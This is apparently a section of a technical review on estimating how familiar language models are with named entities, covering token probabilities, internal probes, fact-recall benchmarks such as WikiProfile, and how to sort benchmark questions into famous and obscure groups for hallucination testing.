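A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and it should find a name that it has often read less surprising. Abdallah and colleagues measured this for the names in their multiple-choice questions, without showing the model the questions. For a name of L tokens, t₁ to t_L, their formula is:

Fam(e) = (1/L) × [log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(t_L | t₁, …, t_L₋₁)]

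This average correlated positively with Wikipedia page views in all 22 open models tested, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.70. The correlation was lowest, at 0.51, for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and rose steadily with size to 0.85 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

Abdallah and colleagues use this result to support page views as a measure of familiarity. It supports name probability equally well, but it shows only that the two proxies agree, because the study did not count exposure. The correlation may also be lower among obscure names, as the correlation between page views and exposure was.

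If the score were not divided by L, every extra token would lower it, so "the Baton Rouge police chief" would look obscure mainly because it is long. Averaging removes that penalty but can favour long names, since the later parts of a name are often easy to predict from the earlier ones.

For example, suppose that one name is a single token with a probability of one in a million, and another has four tokens with probabilities of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100, 1 in 2 and 9 in 10. The average base-10 log probability is −6 for the first name and (−4 − 2 − 0.30 − 0.05) / 4 = −1.59 for the second. The second looks much more familiar, although its total probability is less than half that of the first.

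A name's length in tokens is a weak sign of familiarity, because tokenizers tend to keep common strings whole. Brzezinka tried to match famous and invented names by length, but for the two smaller models the famous athletes still averaged 3.2 tokens and the invented ones 3.9. Token count alone separated the two groups with a score of 0.68. The names of several major Polish cities are single tokens, so no invented town name can match their length.

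Common words inflate this measure as they do text counts, so the painting called *Summer* gets a high score even if the training text never mentions it. Ferrando and colleagues made up a basketball player called Wilson Brown, who might well score higher than a real player with a rare surname because both parts of his name are so common.

A designer could reduce these errors by comparing only names of the same type and token length, or by placing each name after a phrase such as "the painting". Neither method would help much when two people share a name. A low score for a name with unusual spelling may also reflect the spelling more than the model's familiarity with the person.

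### Predicting counts from a model's internal structure

Exposure also seems to affect how simply a model represents facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) used this relationship to estimate how often a name had appeared in the training data without searching it.

Their method starts from facts that share a relation, such as musicians and their instruments. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it holds an internal state for the name, which is a long list of numbers. It transforms this through many layers of calculation into a final state from which it produces "trumpet". If s is the state for the name at a middle layer and o is the final state, the researchers look for a single linear formula that imitates all the calculation in between:

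o ≈ Ws + b

Here W is a table of numbers, and b is a fixed list of numbers. To find them, the researchers measure, for each of eight musicians, how small changes in s would change o. They average these measurements to get W, choose b so that the formula fits the eight examples on average, and adjust the overall scale of W for each relation. The result, called a linear relational embedding, is good if the same W and b also work for other musicians.

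The researchers test the formula for faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of cases in which the formula leads to the same answer as the full model. Causality is the share in which they can use the formula to change the model's answer, for instance by altering its state for Miles Davis so that it outputs "guitar" as his instrument. They prefer causality because the formula can score well on faithfulness when a barely trained model gives the same answer to everything.

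Merullo and colleagues then counted how often the subject and answer of each fact appear in the same stretch of training text. Across relations, the average count correlated with causality at 0.82. Causality correlated less strongly with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the answers alone (0.59).

Causality was consistently above 0.9 once the average count for a relation passed about 1,000 joint appearances for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (an older open model with 6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this threshold was the same early and late in training. However, good linear formulas sometimes form below the threshold, so finding one doesn't prove that the facts were frequent. The thresholds also apply to averages over a whole relation, which may include both famous and obscure musicians.

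To estimate how many times an answer's name (such as "The Beatles") appeared in the language model's training text, the researchers trained a random forest, a program that averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees. Its inputs were faithfulness, causality, a stricter version of causality, the probability that the linear formula and the full model each gave the correct answer, and the full model's accuracy. They always tested it on a relation excluded from its own training data. For OLMo-7B, about 70% of its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count.

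In the test most relevant to models with secret training texts, the researchers trained the forest on one model and applied it to another. GPT-J's training text is public, so they could treat it as secret and then check the predictions against it. They adjusted the predictions only for the total sizes of the two training texts. The table shows the percentage of predictions within a factor of ten of the true count, both for the answer's name and for the subject and answer appearing together.

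| Evidence used | Name, OLMo to GPT-J | Name, GPT-J to OLMo | Joint, OLMo to GPT-J | Joint, GPT-J to OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas | 65 | 49 | 76 | 68 |
| Answer probability and accuracy | 42 | 41 | 66 | 60 |
| Always predicting the average | 31 | 41 | 57 | 67 |

The method clearly beats the alternatives at predicting name counts from OLMo to GPT-J, though these percentages vary by roughly 10 to 15 points between runs. From GPT-J to OLMo, it beats always predicting the average by only 8 points for names and 1 point for joint appearances. The method is weakest at predicting joint counts, which matter most for recall.

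The second row uses the probability of the correct answer to a factual question, not the probability of a name on its own, so it does not rule out the name probabilities of Abdallah and colleagues.

A factor of ten is also a wide margin for sorting entities. If a name occurs 1,000 times, any prediction from 100 to 10,000 counts as correct. Some predictions were much closer. The forest predicted 59 mentions of Caroline Bright, the mother of the actor Will Smith, and her name occurs 48 times. Others were far off, such as 974,550 for the constellation Boötes, which has 2,817 mentions.

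The prediction can change with the fact used to make it. Princess Diana's name occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text. When the researchers used the fact that she was Prince William's mother, the forest predicted 5,826, within a factor of ten. When they used the same fact about Prince Harry, it predicted 131, about 200 times too low. A benchmark might class her as well known or obscure depending on which son it used. Averaging over several facts might help, though the geometric mean of these two predictions is about 870, still 31 times too low.

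Another drawback for sorting a benchmark is that the method estimates the frequency of names that are answers, while benchmarks usually group questions by the entity they ask about. A lower-league footballer, for example, is rarely the answer to a question in any large collection of facts. Merullo and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from these predictions without other evidence.

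### Recognition in a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for activity inside the model that marks a name as familiar. Ferrando and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Many of these features respond to something a person can identify, such as uncertainty or a particular topic.

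The researchers recorded which features were active at the last token of each name, for basketball players, films, cities and songs. They divided the names into known and unknown, according to whether the model could answer questions about them. They scored each feature by the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names. To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types and chose the top ones, which excluded features that responded only to famous players, for example. The highest-scoring features were in the middle layers.

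Changing these features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B changed whether it refused to answer. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature's effect from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced them slightly, and the model then invented facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

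The features also affected how the model retrieves facts. Certain components normally use the name to find an attribute such as a birthplace, and the unknown-entity feature made them use it less.

These experiments show that the features influence refusal. But the researchers made large changes, about twice the size of the model's normal internal state, and these had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments also don't show that a feature's strength increases with exposure. The researchers selected features based only on whether they were on or off, so a feature might be equally active for a name with 10,000 mentions and one with 10 million.

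In 2025, Anthropic's researchers also intervened in Claude's default refusal, which is normally switched off by signs that a name is familiar. According to Sify's *AI Hallucinations Are a Lie*, when they activated Claude's features for known entities and suppressed its refusal, Claude confidently made up facts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

### The Bielik study

Besides athletes, Brzezinka tested cities, writers and musicians, again with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category, for a total of 504 prompts per model. He recorded each model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it began answering.

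He measured familiarity in two ways. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. The other needed no labels and measured how concentrated the activity was. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, then:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σaⱼ² and IPR = Σpᵢ²

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is 1 if a single neuron has all the activity and 0.01 if 100 neurons share it equally. Brzezinka expected activity to be more concentrated when a model recalls a stored fact than when it invents something. He also calculated the entropy of the neurons' shares of activity, which rises as activity spreads out, and reported whichever measure worked better. The table gives the results for athletes.

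| Bielik model | Famous or obscure | Famous or invented | Obscure or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.989 | 0.946 | 0.699 |
| 4.5B | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.741 |
| 7B | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.824 |
| 11B | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.806 |

The first column is the best evidence that the signal reflects familiarity. All its names are real, so odd spellings in invented names cannot explain the result. Length doesn't explain it either, since token counts alone separated famous from obscure athletes with scores of 0.69 for the two smaller models and 0.52 for the two larger ones.

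Some of the separation comes from Brzezinka searching every layer of each model and picking the best result. He estimated how much by shuffling the labels of the famous and invented names and repeating the search thousands of times. The best score on shuffled labels exceeded about 0.70 to 0.715 in 5% of runs. The high scores in the first two columns are far above that level, but the smallest model's 0.699 for obscure against invented names may be mostly chance.

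The signal therefore separates famous names from all others but is much less useful for telling obscure players from invented ones. When it does tell them apart, the reason may be only that the invented names look less plausible. A benchmark designer could use the signal to check the group of famous names, but not to decide which of the remaining names are real.

A probe trained on one type of entity usually worked on the others, with average scores of 0.92 to 0.99. The lowest score, 0.64, came from testing a probe trained on cities on athletes. The prompts for cities began with "What is" and those for people with "Who is". When Brzezinka used "What do you know about" for both cities and writers, a probe trained on writers worked almost perfectly on cities, but probes trained on cities still did less well on writers, especially in the larger models. An effect of prompt wording can be mistaken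 for a difference in familiarity unless the designer keeps the wording constant.

These tests compare the extremes, but a benchmark with several strata needs a graded measure. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, checked whether probe scores also follow popularity. In Bielik and PLLuM, two families of models adapted to Polish, each model's average Spearman correlation between probe score and popularity was between 0.28 and 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3 it was at most 0.11, although the probes still separated real names from invented ones. A probe that makes this distinction well can therefore be nearly useless for ranking names by popularity. The difference between the model families was more closely associated with training on Polish than with model size.

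In a second test of refusal, reported in the follow-up, Gemma-4-12B refused 24% of questions about well-known entities and 73% of those about unknown ones. Changing the model's activations along a single familiarity direction could make it refuse every question about well-known entities or none about unknown ones.

### Sorting a test by the tested model's own signals

All these methods are open to the objection that a benchmark should not sort its questions by the behaviour of the model it is testing. A signal taken from the model may reflect both how often the name appeared in its training data and whether the model can answer the question. If so, the sorting itself produces some of the difference in error rates between groups.

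Suppose a test asks for the birthplaces of 200 lower-league players who have the same exposure. The model answers 100 correctly and 100 incorrectly. Its recognition signal marks players as familiar in 80 of the correct cases and 20 of the incorrect ones. The error rate is then 20% in the familiar group and 80% in the unfamiliar group. A reader who treated these groups as levels of exposure would conclude that exposure strongly affects the error rate, even though it is the same for every player.

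The objection also applies to comparisons between models, because each model's signals sort the entities into different groups. Suppose that one model recognises 150 of the 200 players and another recognises 50. Both err on 10% of the players they recognise and 60% of the rest, so their scores within each group are identical. Over the same 200 questions, however, the first model is wrong 22.5% of the time and the second 47.5%, because the first recognises many more players, which the group scores don't reflect.

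Abdallah and colleagues chose page views because they were comparing 22 models trained on different texts and wanted a measure that did not depend on any of them.

As with differences in exposure, whether a test should hide this difference depends on its purpose. If it is meant to compare what the models do when they lack an answer, they should get identical scores. In the earlier formula, sorting by recognition is meant to hold k roughly equal between models so that the test can compare a.

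The names on a fixed list aren't equally familiar to every model. When Brzezinka gave his Polish prompts to Gemma-4-12B, which is not specialised in Polish, it declined to describe 7 of the 42 famous athletes in all five attempts. The familiarity signal in the Gemma-4 models was weakest for the types of entity whose famous examples are known mainly in Poland. A Polish footballer in the head group of a fixed list may therefore belong in the torso or tail for a model that is not specialised in Polish.

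One way to weaken the link with the outcome is to record the signal before the model answers. Brzezinka's results suggest that such a signal can be fairly independent of whether the answer is right. Among the 42 famous athletes, his measures of concentration did little to separate athletes the models answered correctly about from those they made things up about. The probe was inconsistent, and its score of 0.93 for the largest model rests on only nine athletes with wrong answers. Semantic entropy, which Brzezinka calculated from the answers, is a riskier basis for sorting because it predicted correctness for all the athletes together with scores of 0.78 to 0.87.

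Measuring familiarity early doesn't solve the problem for abstention. Ferrando and colleagues showed that the recognition features help determine whether a model refuses. If a designer sorts names by those features and finds more refusals in the unfamiliar group, the result partly reflects the mechanism used for sorting. It helps explain how the model works, but it doesn't show how refusal depends on exposure.

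Another solution is to sort the entities with a different model. A designer could use the pairwise ranking from OLMo-3.1-32B, or average the rankings of several models, excluding the one under test. If none of the tested models contributes, all of them get the same groups, and their own errors cannot affect the sorting. The ranking might also order obscure entities somewhat better than page views do, though researchers have shown this only for OLMo's own exposure. Models trained on similar text will share some gaps, so the groups would still not be fully independent of the outcome.

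A designer can combine the two kinds of measure by grouping names by page views or text counts, then splitting each group's results by whether the tested model recognises the name. Every model gets the same test, and readers can see whether a model's errors in the tail come from names that were apparently absent from its training data or from names it recognises but has learned little about. Splitting the results by recognition requires many questions. If a model recognises only 10 of the 100 names in the tail group and gets 60% of those 10 wrong, the margin of error on that error rate is about 30 percentage points.

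## Testing what a model knows about an entity

A model may recognise an entity's name and still be unable to answer questions about the entity. Researchers therefore ask it a set of questions about each entity and label the entity by the results. They don't need to estimate exposure, and the method works on commercial models because it only requires reading the replies. But the labels depend on which questions the researchers ask, how many answers they collect and how many of those must be right.

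### Rules for labelling an entity

Ferrando and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models on entity attributes listed in Wikidata. A program compared each reply with the Wikidata value, allowing for small differences in spelling. An entity counted as known if the model gave two right answers and unknown if it gave none. Ferrando and colleagues left out the entities in between because they were looking for recognition signals, and this gave them two clearly different groups to compare. A benchmark built the same way would leave out half-familiar entities, about which a model may be especially likely to mix real facts with invented ones.

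An earlier scheme keeps the middle cases and grades individual facts. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues used it in a 2024 study of whether training on new facts makes models hallucinate. They asked the model each question several times, with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact is "highly known" if the model's most probable answer is always right and "maybe known" if it is sometimes right. A fact is "weakly known" if the most probable answer is never right but random sampling sometimes produces the right one, and "unknown" if the right answer never appears.

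The boundary between the two lowest grades depends on how many answers the tester samples. If a model has a 5% chance of giving a player's correct birthplace, 16 sampled answers will all be wrong 44% of the time. The same fact would be graded unknown in 44% of tests and weakly known in the rest.

*ERBench* (Oh et al., 2024) used a quicker method, asking each model directly whether it knew an entity, such as a Harry Potter film. One evaluation scored each model only on the entities it claimed to know. Another used only entities that all the models claimed to know, so that every model answered the same questions and unfamiliar names could not explain the differences in their scores.

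A model's claim to know something is weak evidence that it does, as the Gemma models' bias towards "yes" showed. The ERBench results also show how much the form of a question matters. Its questions come from databases in which some values determine another. For example, a year, an actor and a director can identify a film, so one question asks whether James Cameron directed a 2009 film in which CCH Pounder appeared. The model should answer yes and name *Avatar* in its explanation.

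GPT-3.5 correctly answered 85% of yes-or-no questions about films it claimed to know, but only 6% of the negated versions. Llama 2 got 5% and 100%, about what a model would score if it nearly always answered "no". When the questions about films were multiple-choice, GPT-3.5 got 97% right and Llama 2 got 93%. A tester who used yes-or-no questions to label entities as known or unknown could therefore reach almost opposite conclusions depending on the wording.

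Checking a model's explanations reveals some lucky guesses. GPT-4 correctly answered 68% of the basic yes-or-no questions about airports, but only 20% of its replies both answered correctly and gave the expected value in the explanation. Some of the other correct answers were probably guesses, although a model can also know a value without mentioning it.

### One player with several labels

The label a footballer receives can depend on how many times the tester asks each question and on the threshold for passing it. Suppose a model names a player's club correctly 90% of the time, his birthplace 70% of the time and his birth year 20% of the time. A tester asks each question once or several times, and the model passes a question if its share of right answers exceeds the threshold. Under Ferrando and colleagues' rule, the player is known if the model passes at least two questions, unknown if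 it passes none and left out if it passes one. The table shows how often each label would result, in per cent.

| Answers per question | Share that must be right | Known | Left out | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any threshold | 70 | 28 | 2 |
| 8 | More than 50% | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 8 | More than 75% | 21 | 65 | 14 |
| 8 | More than 95% | 2 | 44 | 54 |

With a single answer per question, the threshold makes no difference, because the share of right answers is either 0% or 100%. With an unlimited number of answers, the player would be labeled known at the 50% threshold, left out at 75% and labeled unknown at 95%. With eight answers, these outcomes occur 80%, 65% and 54% of the time, respectively. With 32 answers, the player would be labeled known at the 50% threshold 99% of the time.

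More answers therefore make a label more repeatable, but the right threshold still depends on what the label is for. A high threshold suits someone who needs the model to give the right birthplace every time. A low one is better for finding out whether the model has learned anything about the player.

### Encoding and recall in WikiProfile

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use two definitions, a lenient one for what a model has stored and a strict one for what it knows. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, labels facts instead of entities, so a model can know a player's club but not his birthplace. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten questions. One fact concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of the band Friends Again. The ten questions are:

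- Two tests of encoding. In one, the model reads the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name appears and has to continue it. In the other, the text ends with a question asking for his name.
- Four tests of knowledge without that text. Two "direct" questions ask for the bassist, and two "reverse" questions ask for the band. Each pair has one version close to Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday language.
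- Multiple-choice versions of the four knowledge questions.

The model answers each question eight times. If c of the answers are correct and w are wrong, the question's grade is:

g = c / (c + w)

A fact counts as encoded if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tests. It counts as known if the grade is above 0.5 on all four knowledge questions. The grade leaves out abstentions and partly correct answers, so a model that gave one right answer and abstained seven times would get a perfect grade. Such replies were rare.

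The researchers tested knowledge with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They always tested encoding without thinking, because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts and wrote the questions. The researchers discarded a fact if a web search suggested that any of its questions was ambiguous or had several answers. They also read the 237 facts for which four leading models all failed the same question, and removed 43 with flawed questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the answers, and a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample.

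The table gives results for six of the 13 models as percentages of all facts. The second, third and fourth columns of figures add up to the first, apart from rounding.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
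| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly every fact, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. The paper's introduction gives this range as 25–33%. So most of their errors were failures of recall. A benchmark that asked each question once and marked the answer right or wrong could not have shown this.

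Calderon and colleagues' results for the Gemma family suggest that larger models both store more facts and recall them better, although the paper concludes that scaling doesn't necessarily improve recall. The share of encoded facts that the model could recall without thinking was 6% for the smallest version, 24% for the 4-billion-parameter one and 47% for the largest. Recall failures make up a larger share of all facts in the bigger models mainly because those models have encoded more facts that they could fail to recall.

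Much of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the strict definition of "known", which requires correct answers in both directions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. On a benchmark with only direct questions, it would have had about half as many recall failures.

The researchers ran 104 statistical tests comparing the two wordings of the questions and found no significant difference. Nishida and colleagues found that replacing an entity's name often changed the answer, but WikiProfile mainly changes the words around the name, so the two findings are compatible.

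Researchers had already found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that goes from B to A, a problem known as the reversal curse. In the multiple-choice results, when the right answer was among the options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. These results count against one explanation of the curse, that the model never learned the connection from B to A. The models could apparently recognise the band but not always produce its name.

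The averages are less sensitive to sampling than the label of a single fact. When the researchers resampled the answers, with eight per question, the share of facts that passed a given test varied by only about half a percentage point in either direction. A fact near the threshold can still change labels between runs, as the footballer did. Changing the threshold shifted the percentages, but even at 0.99 the leading models had encoded nearly all the facts.

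### Rare facts that a model has stored

Calderon and colleagues compared popular facts, the fifth of their facts from the most viewed Wikipedia pages, with rare facts, the fifth from the least viewed. The table shows the results for Gemini-3-Pro.

| | Most viewed fifth | Least viewed fifth | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, % of facts | 99.5 | 94.5 | 5.0 |
| Known without thinking, % of encoded facts | 84.6 | 63.3 | 21.3 |
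| Known with thinking, % of encoded facts | 95.9 | 83.4 | 12.5 |

The model had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts. Without thinking, it could reliably recall 63.3% of those, or about 60% of all the rare facts. Another 35% or so were facts it had encoded but could not reliably recall, and the remaining 5.5% were facts it had not encoded. Missing information therefore caused only about one in seven of its failures on rare facts.

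A model may have stored facts about a rare entity, although it is commonly assumed to lack them. If a benchmark puts an obscure composer in its tail group and the model gets his birthplace wrong, the model may still have stored the right one. A benchmark designer who wants entities the model cannot have learned about needs stronger evidence than low page views. Low page views still predict errors, because rare facts are harder to recall.

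The difference in size between the gaps is less informative than it looks, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model has a 96% chance of passing any question about a popular fact and an 89.2% chance for a rare one, with independent results. It would encode 99.8% of the popular facts and 98.8% of the rare ones, but know only 84.9% of the popular facts and 63.3% of the rare ones. The recall gap would be about 22 points and the encoding gap about 1 point, even though the encoding and knowledge questions were equally hard.

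This example exaggerates the effect because it treats the results as independent, when a model that passes one wording usually passes the other. The effect doesn't change the finding that Gemini-3-Pro could produce 94.5% of the rare facts when it saw the surrounding text. Some of those answers may be guesses based on the text, although the researchers tried to select facts that it didn't give away.

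The results with thinking are separate evidence that "encoded" describes something real. In the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. If models had passed the encoding tests mostly by guessing, the test results should not have predicted so well which facts thinking could recover. Thinking also made these models' answers more consistent, so the improvement didn't simply come from more varied guesses. The Gemma models' answers, however, became less consistent when the models were prompted to reason step by step.

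The rare facts in this test also differ in kind from facts about a lower-league player. They all come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which most developers probably include in their training text, and each had to pass a check by web search. The test doesn't cover players who have no Wikipedia article. In the three smallest models, from the Gemma family, the recall gap was not much larger than the encoding gap, so it is more reasonable to treat rare facts as missing from small models than from larger ones.

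### Errors that draw on stored knowledge

What a model has learned about an entity can lead to a wrong answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* gives the example of a model that names Chicago instead of Honolulu as Barack Obama's birthplace. Obama and Chicago often occur together in the training text, so the model has learned a strong connection between them. The study calls this an associated error. It calls an error unassociated when the answer has little to do with the entity's name. For example, a model that has learned nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston might give Portland as her birthplace.

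To tell associated wrong answers from unassociated ones, the researchers asked two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. They then blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to the words after it, and measured how much the probabilities of the next word changed. They classed a wrong answer as associated if blocking the name changed the probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise.

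They also divided the people into three groups by Wikipedia page views. The table gives the percentages for LLaMA-3-8B in the lowest and highest groups.

| Answer | Least popular people | Most popular people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 52 |
| Wrong, associated | 1 | 14 |
| Wrong, unassociated | 94 | 34 |

The model gives more correct answers and more associated errors about more popular people. Associated errors were about 1% of all errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular. The true shares may be higher because the cut-off, the average dependence on the name among correct answers, is demanding. Some correct answers must fall below it, so an error could depend on the name as much as they do and still count as unassociated.

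A model's familiarity with a person cannot show that its answer is correct, because correct answers and associated errors both draw on what the model has learned about the person. Page views separated correct answers from unassociated errors with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance, but from associated errors with only 0.48. The probability the model assigned to its answer scored about the same, at 0.86 and 0.49. A classifier using the model's internal activity scored 0.93 and 0.69.

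Filtering out every unassociated error about the most popular people would still leave 14 wrong answers for every 52 correct ones, an error rate of 21%. A user who trusted the model whenever it clearly knew something about the person would still accept those errors.

The researchers found a similar limit when they trained LLaMA-3-8B to decline questions. After training on examples of unassociated errors, the model declined 82% of new questions that had led to such errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of questions that it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% even of the questions that had led to that type of error.

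These percentages come from small models completing sentences about four kinds of fact, so they don't show how often larger models make associated errors. Stronger models can also fail on popular subjects. In WikiProfile, Gemini-3-Pro with thinking turned off failed at least one of the four knowledge questions for 15% of the facts it had encoded from the most viewed pages.

### Problems with using test answers as labels

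A label from test questions applies only to the model that answered them. Restricting a comparison to entities that every model knows gives all the models the same questions, but it can leave very few entities. If one model knows 150 of 200 footballers and another knows 50, they have at most 50 in common, and these will mostly be the famous ones. Adding a weak model shrinks the set for all the others. Oh and colleagues reported no multiple-choice results for Llama 2 on footballers, airports and books because it claimed to know so few of them.

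Each new model also needs new labels. Calderon and colleagues estimate that a full WikiProfile test of a leading commercial model costs about $500, though leaving out the multiple-choice questions or collecting fewer answers would make it cheaper.

Lucky guesses can make an unknown entity look known. Suppose a model knows nothing about a player but has a 25% chance of guessing each attribute. With four attributes, it will get at least two right 26% of the time, and with ten attributes, 76% of the time. A rule that requires two right answers is therefore more lenient for entities with more attributes, and famous entities tend to have more of them in Wikidata. Requiring a fixed share of right answers would reduce this bias.

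Repeating the questions doesn't rule out guessing. A model that answers "Brazilian" for every footballer with a Portuguese name will give the same answer every time, and it will often be right. Questions with many possible answers are harder to guess. If the chance of guessing each attribute correctly is 5%, a model that guesses all four attributes will get at least two right only about 1% of the time. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* leaves out citizenship because a model can often guess it from a name.

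Using the same answers to label entities as known or unknown and to score the model is a more basic problem. Known entities then have fewer errors than unknown ones by definition, so the difference in error rates doesn't measure the effect of familiarity.

Asking the same questions again doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a model gives a player's birthplace correctly 60% of the time. With enough answers, a 50% threshold will label the fact as known, but the model will still be wrong in 40% of new attempts. A benchmark could report this as a 40% hallucination rate on known facts, although the model was just as unreliable during labelling. With a 95% threshold, the expected error rate on a correctly labelled fact would be below 5%, but fewer facts would qualify.

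The choice between "encoded" and "known" similarly affects the earlier formula, in which k is the share of questions whose answers a model knows. If k is the share of facts that GPT-5 has encoded, it is 95%, and most of the model's errors count towards s, the error rate on known questions. If k is the share it can recall without thinking in all four versions, it is about 62%, and the same errors count towards a, the error rate on unknown questions. A report of either rate therefore needs to include the definition of k.

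One solution is to use some questions to label each entity as known or unknown to the model, and other questions to score the model. A tester could ask for a player's club, position and birth year to decide whether the model knows him, then score it on his birthplace. A wrong birthplace for a known player would show that the model knows something about him but lacks or cannot recall this fact. The answer to one question must not reveal the answer to another, as a player's birthplace often reveals his nationality.

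The labels can also reflect how readily a model abstains. If declining to answer counts as a failure, few entities will be labelled as known for a cautious model, and these will tend to be the ones it is surest about. Its error rate on known entities may then be lower than that of a bolder model with the same knowledge. A tester can limit this effect by requiring an answer to every labelling question and allowing abstention only on scored questions.

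## Building groups of famous and obscure real entities

To give every model the same famous and obscure groups, a benchmark designer has to sort real entities by an outside measure, such as page views, rather than by the models' own answers. Choices at almost every step of this process can widen or narrow the gap between the models' error rates on the two groups.

### Choosing the facts and the entities

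A designer who wants to compare models on famous and obscure footballers first has to decide which facts to ask for. A good fact has one short answer, stays the same over time and is hard to guess, so birthplaces are better than nationalities or current clubs. *Head-to-Tail* (2023), an early benchmark that sorts entities into head, torso and tail, leaves out attributes that are vague, have pictures as values, or change over time, such as the last rocket launched from a site.

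Benchmarks should also test facts that ordinary text about the entity tends to state, because otherwise familiarity may hardly matter. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested whether models could give a medical concept's identifying number in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue. It estimated how common each concept was from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. This frequency had a correlation of only −0.04 with how often the models made up a number. One likely reason is that people often write about conditions such as asthma without giving their catalogue numbers. Discharge summaries may also be a poor guide to how often each concept appeared in the models' training data.

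The designer then has to draw entities from each group separately until each is full, because a uniform draw from a large database returns almost nothing but obscure names. Some names will belong to several people or works. A birth year or publication date can tell them apart, but models may ignore it. When *Head-to-Tail* asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, ChatGPT named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with that title. The right answer was Stuart Woods. Errors like this will be more common in the obscure group, because an obscure entity is more likely to have a famous namesake.

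The designer then assigns each entity a proxy for familiarity. No proxy ranks obscure names reliably, and two proxies can disagree. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.35 between page views and mentions in a sample of Wikipedia articles. Page views are a better proxy when they exclude automated traffic and are added up across all articles about the same subject. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) gives the example of Tyre Nichols, whose killing and the protests that followed have separate articles, so neither article's views capture all the attention. Publishing the raw number for each entity lets other researchers regroup the questions.

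### Where to divide the groups

Quantiles put equal numbers of entities in each group, but how famous each group is depends on the list. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) divided 995 public figures into thirds by page views. All of them came from the 1,000 most viewed articles about people on English Wikipedia, so even those in the lowest third are famous.

Fixed page-view cutoffs don't depend on the list of entities, so another researcher can apply them to a different list and get comparable groups, provided that the language edition and period are the same. A thousand monthly views on Polish Wikipedia would indicate much more fame than a thousand on English Wikipedia, which has far more readers. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted entities from Chinese Wikipedia using cutoffs of 1,000 and 100,000 monthly page views, averaged over three years. They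 drew 30 entities from each group to find out which kinds of detail models get wrong most often, but did not report error rates for each group.

*Head-to-Tail* ranks entities by popularity and splits them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity rather than a third of the entities. The most popular entities form the head, the next most popular form the torso, and the rest form the tail. The table shows how many entities are in each group.

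| Entities and measure of popularity | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film and television titles, by votes | 767 | 4,113 | 7,536,482 |
| Goodreads books, by ratings | 3,150 | 7,304 | 126,134 |
| DBpedia entities, by number of stored facts | 103,564 | 1,255,113 | 6,600,206 |

If people ask about films in proportion to the votes they receive, a third of their questions will concern each group, so a standardised score that weights the groups equally will match real use. But the groups are very uneven. Every torso title is among the 4,880 with the most votes, while the tail combines moderately successful films with shorts that hardly anyone has seen. The head contains 0.01% of IMDb titles but 1.3% of DBpedia entities, so "head" means something different in each source.

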